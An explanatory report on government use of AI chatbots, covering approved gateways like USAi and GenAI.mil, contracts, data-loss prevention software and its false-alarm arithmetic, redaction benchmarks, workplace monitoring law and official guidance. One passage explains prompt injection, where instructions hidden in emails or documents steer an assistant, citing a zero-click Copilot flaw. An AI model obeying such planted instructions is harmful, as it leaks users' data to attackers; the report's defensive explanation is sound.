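A gateway is a government website that passes prompts to models from several companies. The main American example is USAi, run for other agencies by the General Services Administration (GSA), the federal government's central purchasing agency. A caseworker might pick a model and upload a family's file. The gateway can record the request and forward it under its own account, so the model's supplier does not learn which employee sent it. The supplier may still receive the family's names, because they are in the file. Its contract with the gateway's operator determines whether it can keep them.

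The operator of a government gateway may also hold a copy of what staff enter. Australia's gateway, GovAI Chat, stores users' chat history, partly for record-keeping. Stored chats would have helped the New South Wales authority, which had to ask a temporary worker for the spreadsheet of flood victims' data. But storing chats also puts text from many agencies in one place, where one intruder or careless administrator could expose all of it.

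### A model on government systems

An agency can also install a model on its own computers. If those computers have no connection to the AI company, the company cannot receive what employees enter, even if the contract would allow it. The agency then has to secure the system, store the logs and install newer models itself. It can install a model that anyone may download without the developer's help, but it needs the company's cooperation to install ChatGPT or Gemini.

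Many government systems are less isolated than this. OpenAI's *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026) describes a version of ChatGPT for the Pentagon's AI portal that runs in an authorised government cloud. Fortune (2026) reported that this version keeps data within its own environment and that OpenAI does not train on that data. Classified networks are more strictly separated, but OpenAI employees may still work on the government's side. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) reports that, under a February 2026 contract amendment, OpenAI will place engineers with military units to help them use its system.

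| Design | Who may read the prompt | Who keeps it | What prevents training on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business account | Agency administrators; the AI company's staff in limited cases | The AI company, usually for a period the agency sets | Contract |
| Gateway | The gateway's operator; the AI company or its cloud host, depending on the contract | The gateway; the AI company if its contract allows | Contract |
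| Isolated government system | Government administrators; company engineers if the government admits them | The government | No connection to the company, as long as nobody exports the logs |

### American civilian agencies

In 2025, GSA began offering agencies ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude for between $0.47 and $1 per agency through its OneGov programme. Those deals were due to end on 30 September 2026, as FedScoop's *OneGov AI deals are ending* (2026) reported. GSA then announced a 27-month agreement with OpenAI, due to start on 1 October. Under this agreement, agencies pay half the normal price for what they use, with no minimum order, and state, local and tribal governments can join.

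GSA says its AI agreements have given about 3.5 million federal employees access to AI tools, but that figure doesn't show how many use them. OpenAI told FedScoop that it had over 1 million government users, including state and local staff. Charging by use may lead agencies to ration the service, and an employee who reaches the limit just before a deadline might turn to a personal account.

GSA launched USAi in August 2025 as a free place for agencies to try out models. By June 2026 more than 25 agencies were using it, and GSA planned to add 60 more by the end of the year, according to MeriTalk (2026). In September GSA introduced a platform fee and usage charges, according to FedScoop's *USAi is no longer free for federal agencies, website update says*. Zach Whitman, GSA's chief AI officer, told MeriTalk (2026) that USAi gives agencies a baseline level of access and is not meant to replace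 everything they buy.

An employee with an approved account may still not be allowed to paste in controlled unclassified information (CUI). Cloud services for federal agencies normally need a security authorisation from FedRAMP, a programme with several levels of authorisation. At the end of 2025, GSA (2025) expected to complete the first three authorisations under a fast track for AI chatbots in January 2026, all at the Low level. Low is for information whose loss would do limited harm, and federal rules require at least the next level, Moderate, for CUI. Carahsoft's *OpenAI ChatGPT Enterprise for Government Procurement through GSA OneGov*, a reseller's page, advertises "FedRAMP-authorized" ChatGPT with data storage only in the United States, but that term doesn't specify the level, which a buyer also needs to know.

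### The Pentagon's GenAI.mil

The Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, opened GenAI.mil in December 2025 with Google's Gemini and added versions of ChatGPT and xAI's Grok on 31 August 2026. The department has accredited ChatGPT Mil for controlled unclassified information (CUI) at Impact Level 5, which DefenseScoop's *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (2026) describes as the department's highest authorisation for cloud systems that hold sensitive unclassified data. A logistics officer can therefore summarise a CUI report on GenAI.mil, whereas entering the report into a personal ChatGPT account would be an unauthorised disclosure.

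On 22 September James Mazol, a deputy undersecretary, said that 1.7 million of the department's 3 million personnel had used the portal and that about half a million used it nearly every day. He also said the department would put frontier models on its secret and top-secret networks (Harper (2026), in *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'*). Two days later, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham (2026)) reported a higher figure from another senior official. The portal cannot have had more users in one week than in total, so at least one number is wrong or out of date, probably Mazol's, because the department had already given 1.7 million in August.

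The average user had done little with the portal by spring. In May, CDO Magazine (2026) reported 1.3 million users, 57 million prompts and 6.9 million uploaded documents, or about 44 prompts and five documents per user in roughly five months.

### Australia and Britain

Australia's GovAI Chat is at a much earlier stage. The Department of Finance (2026) began an eight-week trial for up to 5,000 public servants on 28 April 2026 and hoped to expand it to 20,000 from July. techpartner.news' *Dept of Finance sounds out market for future expansion* (2026) reported that the service was still in its first phase and that the department was asking suppliers about possible alternatives. The government has budgeted A$166.4 million over three years for GovAI Chat and the wider GovAI platform, according to the Department of Finance's *AI in Government* (2026).

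The Department of Finance's *Introducing the APS AI Plan* says GovAI Chat will keep all data in Australia and under government control. But the first trial allowed only OFFICIAL information, which staff may already put into public chatbots if their agency agrees, so it would not have helped a caseworker with a sensitive file. Department of Finance staff could already use more sensitive material in Microsoft 365 Copilot, on the department's own network, than in the purpose-built GovAI Chat. The government intended to allow PROTECTED information in GovAI Chat from late 2026.

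Britain has no single AI service for all officials. The Ministry of Justice uses Microsoft 365 Copilot and ChatGPT Enterprise, and planned to give every employee a secure chatbot by the end of 2025. The ministry lists summarising case files among the uses, which is close to what the worker in Victoria did without permission. Computer Weekly reports that the tax authority, HMRC, has also introduced Copilot, with training that stresses human judgement. Government developers have built a separate package of tools, called Humphrey, on top of commercial models. Departments decide what information their staff may put into each tool.

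### What the trials measured

Official trials have mostly tested whether AI saves time. In Australia, about 7,600 staff in more than 60 agencies tried Microsoft 365 Copilot from January to June 2024. In the evaluation, 69% of survey respondents said it made their work faster and 61% said it improved quality, but only about a third used it every day.

The largest British trial gave Copilot to 20,000 officials for the last three months of 2024. They reported saving an average of 26 minutes a day, which the government presented as nearly two weeks a year. They rated their satisfaction 7.7 out of 10 and used Copilot most in the meeting program Teams, according to Government Transformation's *Government trial shows AI use saves civil servants two weeks per year*. Computer Weekly's *Microsoft Copilot AI saves civil service hours of admin work* reported that over a third claimed to save more than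 half an hour a day.

These are participants' own estimates, and people are poor at judging how long a task would otherwise have taken. The Department for Business and Trade evaluated its own part of the trial more closely and found no robust evidence that the time saved had made staff more productive. The Department for Work and Pensions later compared Copilot users with colleagues who had no licence and estimated a saving of 19 minutes a day. This comparison is a better design, but it still relied on surveys.

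Programmers reported larger time savings. *Government coders using AI to each save 28 days a year* describes a British trial in which public bodies took up more than 1,250 licences for coding assistants. Coders may well have the most to gain from an approved tool, since the Samsung engineers turned to ChatGPT for the same kind of help.

### Whether staff stopped using consumer chatbots

The headline results of the British and Australian trials do not show whether staff used consumer chatbots less once they had an approved tool. An official could save 26 minutes a day with Copilot and still paste files into ChatGPT at home. A trial would have to track the use of both to detect this, and no government seems to have published a before-and-after comparison.

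The growth of GenAI.mil does not show whether it replaced consumer chatbots. Mazol said that only about 80,000 people in the department were using generative AI when the administration took office, mostly with models built in-house. That count probably missed anyone using a personal account. Some of the 1.7 million later users may have given up consumer chatbots, while others had never used AI at work. If 1% of the 6.9 million documents uploaded by May would otherwise have gone to consumer chatbots, GenAI.mil prevented 69,000 disclosures; if none would have, it only increased AI use.

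Some staff may keep using consumer chatbots if they can work faster with them than on government systems. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) cites a US official with access to GenAI.mil who described paying for Claude personally and doing in 20 minutes at home what takes four hours on government systems. The official complained of being unable to build agents on GenAI.mil or connect it to an email inbox. Another Pentagon official had said in April that the workforce had created 100,000 agents on the platform, so access may vary, or the two may have meant different things by "agents". The official who paid for Claude did not say what information went into the personal account.

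The approved version can also be older. A person familiar with OpenAI's work told DefenseScoop that ChatGPT launched on GenAI.mil with GPT-5.4 Terra and that the newer GPT-5.6 Terra would follow "soon".

A Thomson Reuters study from July 2026, cited by FedScoop, found that 27% of government professionals used AI tools their organisation had not approved. By then the cheap federal deals had been running for most of a year. Unapproved use is still common, but without an earlier survey of the same people, the figure cannot show whether it has fallen. In the Canadian survey, too, some public servants used public tools alongside their employer's.

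Approved services probably reduce risky uploads, because a caseworker who can summarise a file in a permitted tool has less reason to use a forbidden one, especially if the permitted tool is already open. The size of the effect is unknown, but it should be small where the approved service excludes the sensitive files that staff most need help with.

### Files that staff could already open

Assistants that search an agency's files can expose information to the wrong people inside the agency. Suppose that in 2019 someone created a folder of notes on complaints against employees and mistakenly shared it with the whole department. Nobody noticed because nobody had a reason to look there. Then a colleague asks Copilot about a particular manager, and it summarises the notes.

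Microsoft says Copilot shows people only material they already have permission to open. That is accurate, but many organisations have granted far more permissions than they intended, so Copilot can show employees files they were not meant to see. Before AI search, an employee would have needed to know that the folder existed or guess the right keywords. The Australian trial's evaluators warned that weak information management could lead Copilot to show sensitive material inappropriately.

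An agency can limit the damage by reviewing its most sensitive folders first and excluding them from Copilot's search until it has corrected the permissions. The review takes time because only the people who own the files know who needs them. Blocking ChatGPT does not address this problem, because a consumer chatbot can reach a folder only if someone uploads its contents or connects the chatbot to the agency's files.

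### The Copilot email fault and hidden instructions

In January 2026, customers reported that Copilot was summarising emails it should have been blocked from processing. Organisations can block it by labelling an email "confidential" and setting a data-loss prevention rule. A coding error meant that these restrictions did not work in Copilot Chat for messages in users' Sent Items and Drafts folders. Microsoft began rolling out a fix in early February, and the news site BleepingComputer made the fault public later that month.

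Microsoft said that the fault had not given anyone access to information they were not already authorised to see. Copilot was summarising emails for the people who had written them, which was far less serious than showing them to strangers. England's National Health Service, which had posted a notice about the fault for its staff, told the BBC that the fault had not exposed patient information. But customers had set the rule to keep certain text away from Copilot, and it did not work for some weeks. Although the agencies had a contract, a security review and the right settings, they could do little except wait for Microsoft to fix the fault.

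Outsiders can also try to misuse an approved assistant through prompt injection, which means placing instructions in a document or email that the assistant is likely to read. This works because a language model receives the user's request and the document's contents as one stream of text, and cannot reliably distinguish the user's instructions from those in the document. In June 2025, the security company Aim Security disclosed a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that could have let an attacker obtain internal data by sending an employee an email, even if the employee didn't click on anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw and said it had affected no customers.

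The danger is greatest when an assistant can read private files, receives text from outsiders and can send information out. Child protection staff get emails from parents, lawyers and schools all day, so an agency cannot simply keep outside text away from the assistant. It can require the employee's approval before the assistant sends anything or opens a web address, though this makes the assistant less convenient to use. An ordinary chatbot that has access only to what the caseworker pastes in can leak much less.

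### Contracts and training

An approved service keeps government text out of training only if its contract forbids training on that text, and American agencies do not yet have a standard clause forbidding it. GAO, the congressional auditor, lists protecting government data among the difficulties agencies reported in buying AI.

In March 2026, GSA published a draft clause that would bar suppliers from using government data to train or improve any AI model, and from keeping it longer than the contract allows. A revised version in June kept the ban on training, according to Pub K Group, and covers both what employees type and what the model answers. Venable's *GSA Proposes Revisions to Clause on Basic Safeguarding of Data* (2026) explains that suppliers would have to report an incident affecting government data within 72 hours and then send daily updates. The users whose images OpenAI's agents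 posted online had no such protections.

The June version exempts AI embedded in a common commercial product, such as a word processor, and AI that is incidental to what the agency is buying. The law firm Venable points out that the draft does not define "incidental". Staff write much of their sensitive text in word processors, so a broad reading would leave a large gap in coverage. An assistant bought separately, such as Microsoft 365 Copilot, seems less likely to be exempt.

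The clause was still a proposal in June, when GSA (2026) asked for comments before deciding whether to begin formal rulemaking. GSA says the new OpenAI agreement includes its "AI terms and conditions" to help protect government data. Agencies that buy elsewhere need to check their own contracts for similar protections.

The Intercept sued for more than 400 pages of documents on agreements that the Pentagon signed with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI in July 2025. All four agreements allow the companies to receive test datasets for military uses and briefings on operations and threats, "to inform development / release of technologies". The companies' models are also expected to undergo "iterative refinement". This wording shows that the military deliberately shares some sensitive information with AI companies to improve their products. It does not give the companies permission to train on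 what soldiers type into GenAI.mil, though many of the pages are heavily redacted. An agency that forbids training on prompts should therefore check whether another part of the contract lets the supplier learn from the same information.

OpenAI told The Intercept that its agreement bars the military from using its models for mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons or making high-stakes automated decisions. Its answer did not address data. Anthropic, Google and xAI did not comment.

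### Dependence on one supplier

A government that relies on one company's model can lose access to it in a day. In early 2026, the Pentagon wanted to use Claude for "all lawful purposes", but Anthropic refused to drop contract terms that restricted its use for mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. On 27 February, President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and GSA announced that it was removing them from USAi and from its main purchasing schedule.

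A federal court in California paused the order on 26 March, and GSA restored Anthropic's products (GSA, 2026). Until then, people on USAi could switch to another company's model on the same website. An agency that had bought only Claude would have had no approved chatbot until it arranged a new one. Staff might be most inclined to use their own accounts during such a gap, but nobody has reported whether they did.

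Two courts then reached different results in cases brought under separate laws. In August the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled against the government, and its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) calls the record behind the government's actions "slim". On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the Pentagon's exclusion of Claude under a 2018 supply-chain law, with one judge dissenting (D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026); ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026)).

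Moving to other suppliers took the military more than six months. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, told reporters on 10 September that about 90% of the classified work had moved. He said it was a mistake for the department to have been "solely reliant on one model", whichever company made it. The department now wants several models on its systems to avoid being locked in to one supplier.

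Humphrey, the UK government's AI tool, has raised similar worries because it depends on models from large American companies. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology replied that using the technology "in no way limits our ability to regulate it", and noted that the health service both buys and regulates medicines (The Guardian's *UK government rollout of Humphrey AI tool raises fears*). This comparison addresses the concern about regulation better than the one about dependence, since a hospital can also run short of a medicine that only one company makes.

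Employees' habits can keep an agency with a supplier even when its contract lets it leave. Jessica Tillipman, who studies government procurement law at George Washington University, told a webinar that "most people just stay with whatever it is" because moving is so painful. Tillipman argues that agencies had the most bargaining power before the $1 deals ended and should have used it to secure good terms. OpenAI's new agreement has no minimum order, so an agency can leave at any time under the contract. But its staff may have a year of saved projects and chats in ChatGPT, which the agency would need to move before it could credibly threaten to leave over how OpenAI handles its data.

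## Software that detects sensitive text before it is sent

An agency that does not want to block a chatbot completely can use data-loss prevention (DLP) software to stop only sensitive prompts. The software has to scan text before it leaves the agency and classify it almost instantly as sensitive or harmless. It misses some sensitive text and flags some harmless text.

### Where the software reads the text

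An agency can install DLP in four places, and each gives it a different view of what employees send.

| Place | What the software can read | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Work device | Text that employees paste and files they upload | Anything on another device |
| Browser | Text and files that employees submit to listed websites | Unlisted websites, and other browsers unless the agency blocks them |
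| Office network | Web traffic from any program, if the agency can decrypt it | Traffic it cannot decrypt, and devices that bypass the network |
| AI service | Prompts to that service | Every other AI service |

On a work device, the software can act when an employee pastes text. In Microsoft's example, an employee tries to paste credit card numbers into ChatGPT, and the company's Purview software can block the paste or show a warning that the employee can override.

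Data loss prevention software in the browser depends on a list of websites. Microsoft's list for its Edge browser includes ChatGPT, Gemini and DeepSeek but not Claude. The same chatbot can have two entries, such as QwenAI and Qwen Chat, and an agency that selects only one may leave the other uncovered.

A check inside the AI service covers only services that the employer controls. In November 2025, Microsoft began previewing a check that looks for sensitive information in Copilot prompts, according to Office 365 IT Pros' *Purview Launches New DLP Policy to Control Copilot Prompts* (2025). It would not cover a file that an employee pastes into a personal ChatGPT account.

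### How it recognises sensitive text

The simplest method is to search for patterns. Microsoft's guidance for Australian agencies gives the example of a freedom of information request number, such as FOI2023-123. Few other pieces of text have three fixed letters, a year, a hyphen and three digits, so a match is probably correct. An Australian public service employee number is just eight digits, which could also be a date or an invoice number. An agency can reduce these false alarms by requiring a phrase such as "employee number" near the digits.

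Some numbers, such as credit card numbers, include a digit calculated from the others, so software can reject about nine in ten random numbers of the right length. An agency can also give the software a list of real client numbers to match, which works better than searching for any number of the same length.

The software can also check for labels, either by searching the text for "OFFICIAL: Sensitive" or by reading a label stored in the file's properties. A text search has to exclude the ordinary word "official" and the OFFICIAL inside UNOFFICIAL. If the caseworker copies three paragraphs from the middle of a labelled document, the label usually isn't copied with them.

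Some labels also encrypt the file, so a chatbot that receives it cannot read it. Microsoft, which sells the labelling software, calls this one of the most effective protections against shadow AI. An employee who can open the file may still be able to copy its text, unless the label's settings block copying.

A fingerprint is a short code that software calculates from a known document. In Microsoft's system, an agency uploads a blank form, and the software looks for documents that contain the form's standard wording. A child protection service could fingerprint its risk assessment form and detect completed copies, whatever the family's name. The agency chooses how much of the wording must match, from 30% to 90%, or requires an exact match, which fails if a single word is changed. The system cannot detect scanned images, password-protected files or documents that lack part of the form's original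 text. It could therefore miss two pages pasted from a forty-page file.

Classifiers are models that learn from examples instead of following a fixed rule. An agency might train one on several hundred disciplinary letters and several hundred ordinary ones. The classifier could then recognise a new disciplinary letter even if the letter had no label or staff number. A language model can do something similar from written instructions, and can use the surrounding sentences to distinguish a child's date of birth from the date of a meeting.

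### A secret in other words

Instead of pasting the memo about closing the government's two smallest prisons after the election, an official might type, "Draft a kind letter to staff at two small sites that we won't need after the vote." Pattern searches, label checks and fingerprints would all miss this request because it contains no identity number, label or passage from the memo.

A language model might flag the letter as describing unannounced job losses. But the flag would be unreliable, because the same sentence could describe two warehouses whose closure was reported in last week's newspapers. To flag such letters reliably, the detector would need a current list of the government's secrets, which would itself be very sensitive.

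Exact matching can also undercount leaks in tests. *Observable Channels, Not Just Storage* (2026) examined 200 samples of output from AI agents. Exact matching found 88 leaks. People or software judging the meaning would have counted 12 more, which gave away useful sensitive information in different words.

### What happens after a match

Data loss prevention (DLP) software can log the prompt, warn the employee, remove the sensitive parts or block the whole prompt. Logging doesn't interrupt the employee, but the text still reaches the chatbot. Blocking keeps the text from being sent, but it stops the employee's work when the software flags a harmless prompt by mistake.

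*Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale* (2026) describes how a payments company handles prompts to outside models. The company finds sensitive details using pattern matching and a detection model run on its own systems, and sets a separate rule for each use. It can block the prompt, or it can mask the details or replace them with realistic substitutes, then restore the originals in the answer. Masking can ruin the task, since a model cannot apply an age limit if the date of birth is hidden. A substitute date lets the model apply the limit, but the answer could be wrong if the substitute changes the person's age.

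If the check fails to finish, the company does not send the prompt. This is safer than sending unchecked text, but an outage in the detector also stops everyone who depends on it from sending prompts. The company treats the system as a way to reduce exposure and does not guarantee that it will catch all sensitive text.

### Why most alerts can be wrong

Suppose employees of a large government send 200,000 prompts a day and 1% of them, or 2,000, are sensitive. Suppose also that the government's detector catches 90% of the sensitive prompts and wrongly flags 5% of the non-sensitive ones.

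| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive prompts | 1,800 | 200 | 2,000 |
| Harmless prompts | 9,900 | 188,100 | 198,000 |
| Total | 11,700 | 188,300 | 200,000 |

Only 1,800 of the 11,700 alerts, or about 15%, are correct. The detector wrongly flags a small share of harmless prompts, but harmless prompts outnumber sensitive ones 99 to 1.

If p is the share of prompts that are sensitive, r the share of those that the detector catches, and f the share of harmless prompts that it flags, the share of alerts that are right is

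p × r / (p × r + (1 − p) × f)

If staff spent two minutes on each alert, they would need 390 hours a day, or the full working day of about 52 people. Most alerts would be false alarms, so staff might start dismissing them without reading them properly. They would also not see the 200 sensitive prompts that the detector missed.

Catching every sensitive prompt would raise the share of correct alerts only from 15% to 17%. Cutting the false alarm rate from 5% to 0.5% would raise it to about 65%. The government would then have 2,790 alerts a day, enough work for about 12 reviewers. But a stricter detector usually misses more sensitive prompts, so the agency has to decide whether missed prompts or false alarms are worse.

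The same detector's alerts are right much more often where sensitive prompts are common. If half of a child protection office's prompts are sensitive, about 95% of the alerts there will be right. An agency could therefore send alerts from that office to human reviewers and use automatic warnings elsewhere.

Automatic warnings send false alarms to employees instead of reviewers. If 20,000 employees sent the 200,000 prompts, each would see a mistaken warning about every two days. *SafeGPT* (2026), which describes a detector for company prompts, found that most of the detector's false alarms came from harmless mentions of internal project names and technical terms. This was a reason to warn employees or redact the text in such cases instead of blocking the prompt.

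### Tests of detection and redaction

*LLM-Redactor* (Agyemang, Kponyo and colleagues, 2026) tested redaction on 1,300 invented prompts containing 4,014 marked sensitive items. In ordinary prose with personal details, pattern matching alone missed all or part of 81% of the items. Adding Presidio, a free Microsoft tool that also recognises names, cut this to 15%. In program code, the same combination missed all or part of 59%.

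The software initially missed most employee numbers, but it missed none after the researchers added a pattern for that format. An agency that knows the format of its own case numbers could easily do the same.

Redaction failed when the context identified someone, such as a finance chief whose wife works for a competitor. In a sample of 20 such prompts, a language model judged that 95% still identified the person or organisation after redaction, the same share as before. Having another model rewrite the prompts did not help. The sample was small and the judge was a fairly weak model, but the result fits OVIC's warning that a file without names can still identify a family.

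Redaction also made the answers less useful. For prompts containing personal details, a judge model rated the answer to the original prompt above the answer to the redacted one 78% of the time. The model that wrote the answers was small, so a stronger one might handle missing names better. Agyemang and colleagues defined a false alarm rate but did not report one, so the results do not show how much harmless text the tools removed.

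The researchers' best practical system leaked 0.6% of personal details, mainly because a small model on the user's computer answered 94% of those prompts without sending them anywhere.

In *REDACT*, Vats, Agrawal and colleagues (2026) compared five detectors on 1,000 invented records in 25 languages. The researchers work for ServiceNow, which sells workplace software. They measured recall (the share of sensitive items a detector finds) separately for the most sensitive information, such as health, religion and criminal offences.

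| Detector | Recall on the most sensitive information |
|---|---|
| Presidio | 7% |
| GLiNER, a small name-finding model | 42% |
| OpenAI Privacy Filter | 57% |
| GPT-4.1 | 74% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 77% |

Presidio found 23% of the least sensitive items, such as cities and job titles, and did worst on the most sensitive ones. An office that works only in English might get better results from it. The Privacy Filter's 57% came largely from account and identity numbers, and it had trouble with subjects such as religion.

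The two large language models did best, and newer ones may do better. But an agency that checks its text with a consumer version of one discloses that text to an AI company in the process. It needs a detector that runs on its own computers or is covered by a suitable contract.

*Utility-Preserving De-Identification for Math Tutoring* (2026) tested detection software on mathematics tutoring and found that false alarms were the main problem. One version of Presidio found about 75% of the personal details, but only about 25% of the items it flagged were personal. It often mistook mathematical notation for identifying numbers. Several language models found a similar share of the personal details with far fewer false alarms. Presidio might raise similar false alarms on a treasury official's budget figures.

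People also disagree about what to remove. *RedactionBench* (Brynjólfsson, Jayakrishnan and colleagues, 2026) compared 35 models on 200 documents, about half of them based on real ones. Eighty-five people also redacted some of the same material. They agreed with the researchers on 89.4% of the items that always need redacting and 94.1% of the text that is always safe, but on only 47.7% of the items that depend on context, such as a phone number that might be in a public directory.

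The researchers work for A10 Networks, a security company. On their scale, where 1 is perfect, the strongest group of models averaged 0.71 on all the documents and the Privacy Filter scored 0.58. On the 48 documents that people also redacted, those models scored 0.81 and the people 0.77. Human reviewers would therefore not settle the ambiguous cases either. An agency would first have to write down which details it considers sensitive, and when.

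Few tests measure both how much sensitive text redaction misses and how much harmless text it removes. *Redacting Personal Data* (2026) measures both on invented text, including how many harmless business terms survive. None of these tests used real prompts from government employees, which may contain more half-finished sentences, local abbreviations and mixed subjects than the test material.

### Warnings at the moment of sending

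*Understanding Users' Privacy Reasoning and Behaviors During Chatbot Use* (Nezhad, Castro and Arroyo, 2026) studied a warning that appeared after users pressed "send" but before the text left the browser. Ten computer science students used a copy of ChatGPT for tasks such as summarising emails and searching contracts, first without the warning and then with it. The researchers did not tell them beforehand that the study was about privacy.

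Without the warning, eight of the ten students showed no sign of thinking about privacy, and one of the others barely used the chatbot. When the warning appeared, three students removed everything it flagged and five removed some of it. The warning also let students replace details with fake ones or make them less specific, for example by keeping only the year of a birth date.

The researchers had deliberately left some sensitive details unflagged, including bank account and insurance numbers. Only one student looked for these details and removed them. Four others noticed some or suspected they were there, but did nothing about them. Employees may likewise treat a prompt without a warning as safe, even if the detector has missed something.

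One student stopped removing personal details after switching off training, trusting OpenAI to keep its promise not to use the chats. Another admitted to being more careful with their own details than with other people's. That is worrying because caseworkers mostly handle other people's details. The study shows how people might react, but it involved only ten students and invented data, so it can't be used to estimate how often employees would react the same way.

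A longer study suggests that awareness of risks may not be enough to change behaviour. In *Safety Nudges*, Elangovan, Wedgwood and colleagues (2026) gave 45 frequent chatbot users a browser tool for two weeks that flagged problems in their conversations. Nearly all said they had become more aware of possible harms, but the researchers found no clear change in behaviour overall. The warnings appeared after the chatbot had replied and were mostly about problems in its answers, such as flattery or overconfidence. A warning that holds back a prompt may work better because the employee has to decide whether to send it.

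Neither study measured whether employees paste fewer real work files after months of warnings.

### What the software cannot see

Web traffic is encrypted, so a DLP tool on the office network cannot read a prompt unless the agency decrypts it. The agency usually installs its own security certificate on work devices. The devices then accept the agency's proxy in place of the chatbot's website, and the proxy decrypts the text, inspects it and encrypts it again. Some programs reject the agency's certificate, so the agency has to block them or let their traffic through unread.

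Data loss prevention (DLP) software in the browser can read text before it is encrypted, but Microsoft warns that some AI services, including Meta AI, sometimes send content in an encoded form that can interfere with its DLP rules. On computers the agency does not manage, Microsoft's protections apply only in the employee's work profile. Employees can avoid them by switching to a personal profile or a private window, or by using a phone.

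A screenshot turns text into a picture, which ordinary pattern searches cannot read. Software that recognises letters in images can recover the text, including protective markings, though it takes extra processing and can misread poor scans. Microsoft is previewing a control that stops employees from taking screenshots in certain work applications. Neither helps if an employee photographs the monitor with a personal phone.

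Software that watches only for copying, pasting and uploading may also miss text that a browser's built-in AI assistant reads. If the caseworker has the family's file open in a web-based case system, the assistant may be able to read it directly from the page and summarize it on request. The agency may have to turn the assistant off in the browser's settings or choose a browser that lets it control which pages the assistant can read.

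### Reading employees' prompts

DLP software has to inspect harmless prompts to find the sensitive ones, and some of the harmless prompts will be private. An employee might ask a chatbot about a medical condition, a dispute with a manager or how to join a union. An alert system may also store a copy of each flagged prompt for reviewers. In the example of 200,000 prompts, the system would collect 1,800 sensitive texts a day in one place, which creates the same risk as a gateway's stored chats.

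The British data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), published guidance on workplace monitoring in 2023. Employers must tell workers what they monitor and why, keep only relevant information and use the least intrusive method that achieves their purpose (ICO (2023)). They must also assess the risks beforehand if the monitoring is likely to pose a high risk to workers' rights. The ICO's *Specific data protection considerations for different ways or methods of monitoring workers* recommends such an assessment for data-loss prevention, and notes that people expect more privacy when they work from home. The ICO is reviewing this guidance after a change in the law.

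The ICO suggests a less intrusive approach in which suspicious traffic is blocked and the worker can ask for a review. An agency could use software to block suspicious prompts automatically and have a person read only those that employees appeal. This would greatly reduce how much reviewers read, though employees with a deadline might use a chatbot on a phone instead of appealing.

France's data protection regulator, the CNIL, warns in its *Recommandation sur le déploiement d’un serveur mandataire web filtrant* (2026) that decrypting employees' web traffic breaks a secure channel and exposes readable data on the employer's equipment. It recommends exempting low-risk sites such as banks, health services and public administrations, and not keeping the contents of requests unless they contain malicious software. The recommendation is not binding and expressly excludes data loss prevention (DLP).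 An agency that decrypts prompts to look for leaks creates the same exposure, but it cannot avoid this by exempting chatbots, because those are the sites it wants to inspect.

### Who acts on the alert

An alert helps only if someone acts on it. Monitoring systems at CISA and in New South Wales both detected uploads to ChatGPT, but the flood victims whose information was uploaded in New South Wales waited months to be told.

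Even a response as quick as Eindhoven's report to its regulator cannot undo the disclosure. But an agency that contacts the employee the same day can ask for a copy of the exact file and then have the chat deleted, before the employee leaves or forgets which file it was. If the alert is about the head of the agency, the person who follows it up needs to report to someone other than the head.

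## Government guidance and the duties that follow an upload

When no block or warning appears, an employee has only written rules to follow, and these are quite different from one government to another. An Australian official has to know the security marking of the text, a Pakistani official has to know which tools the department has approved, and a Scottish official has to imagine showing the text to a member of the public. After an upload, the agency has further duties under privacy and records law, some of which conflict.

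### Australia: the marking decides

In 2023 Australia's Digital Transformation Agency told federal staff to use public chatbots only in low-risk situations. The agency saw an "unacceptable risk" in using them to make decisions or write application code, according to Information Age's *Government warns on generative AI use*. It replaced this advice in October 2025. The law firm Mallesons, in its commentary *Not sensitive?*, describes the change as a shift from caution to controlled access.

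Federal staff may now put OFFICIAL text into public tools if their agency agrees, but not personal information or anything marked OFFICIAL: Sensitive or above. The Digital Transformation Agency also tells them to leave out other people's copyright material and to assume that anything they enter could become public. That assumption fits poorly with the permission to enter OFFICIAL text, because much of that text is unpublished. An official with a draft press release marked OFFICIAL could be unsure whether to enter it, since it might become public before its release date.

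Agencies also have to consider who runs the chatbot. The Department of Home Affairs' *OFFICIAL Information Use with Generative Artificial Intelligence* allows them to offer staff products from OpenAI, Anthropic or a certified hosting company without investigating foreign ownership. Google is certified, and the department confirmed in iTnews' *Home Affairs to unleash AI on sensitive government data* that it had approved Gemini. Before offering any other company's products, an agency must assess whether foreign owners or governments could influence that company.

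The exemption covers only the ownership check, and agencies must still authorise each tool. Who owns a company also has little to do with whether it trains on users' chats. An official could probably follow every federal rule while pasting routine text into a free ChatGPT account with training switched on.

The Digital Transformation Agency advises agencies to allow public tools by default, adjust access according to each person's role and clearance, and add technical controls such as upload blockers and splash screens, which can remind staff of the rules before a chatbot opens. An upload blocker would stop the caseworker from attaching the family's file as a PDF, but might not stop them from pasting its text.

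### Britain and Ireland: publicity and permission

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) first gave advice on ChatGPT in March 2023. *ChatGPT and large language models*, by NCSC technical directors David C and Paul J, advised people not to enter sensitive information into public chatbots or ask questions that would cause problems if made public. A question can be sensitive because of who asks it, as when a chief executive asks how best to lay off an employee. Several harmless questions from one login can also be revealing when combined.

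A rule based on document markings can miss sensitive information in a question typed from scratch, because the question has no marking. An official planning to close two small prisons could reveal the plan by asking a chatbot how much notice a government must give prison staff. The Cabinet Office's June 2023 guidance addressed this risk by barring civil servants from entering anything that revealed the government's unpublished intentions.

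Under the Scottish Government's simpler test, staff may share only what they would be happy to share with a member of the public, according to *Scottish civil servants told not to discuss policy with ChatGPT* (Villegas, 2025). Taken literally, this is stricter than the Australian rule, since most unpublished drafts would fail it.

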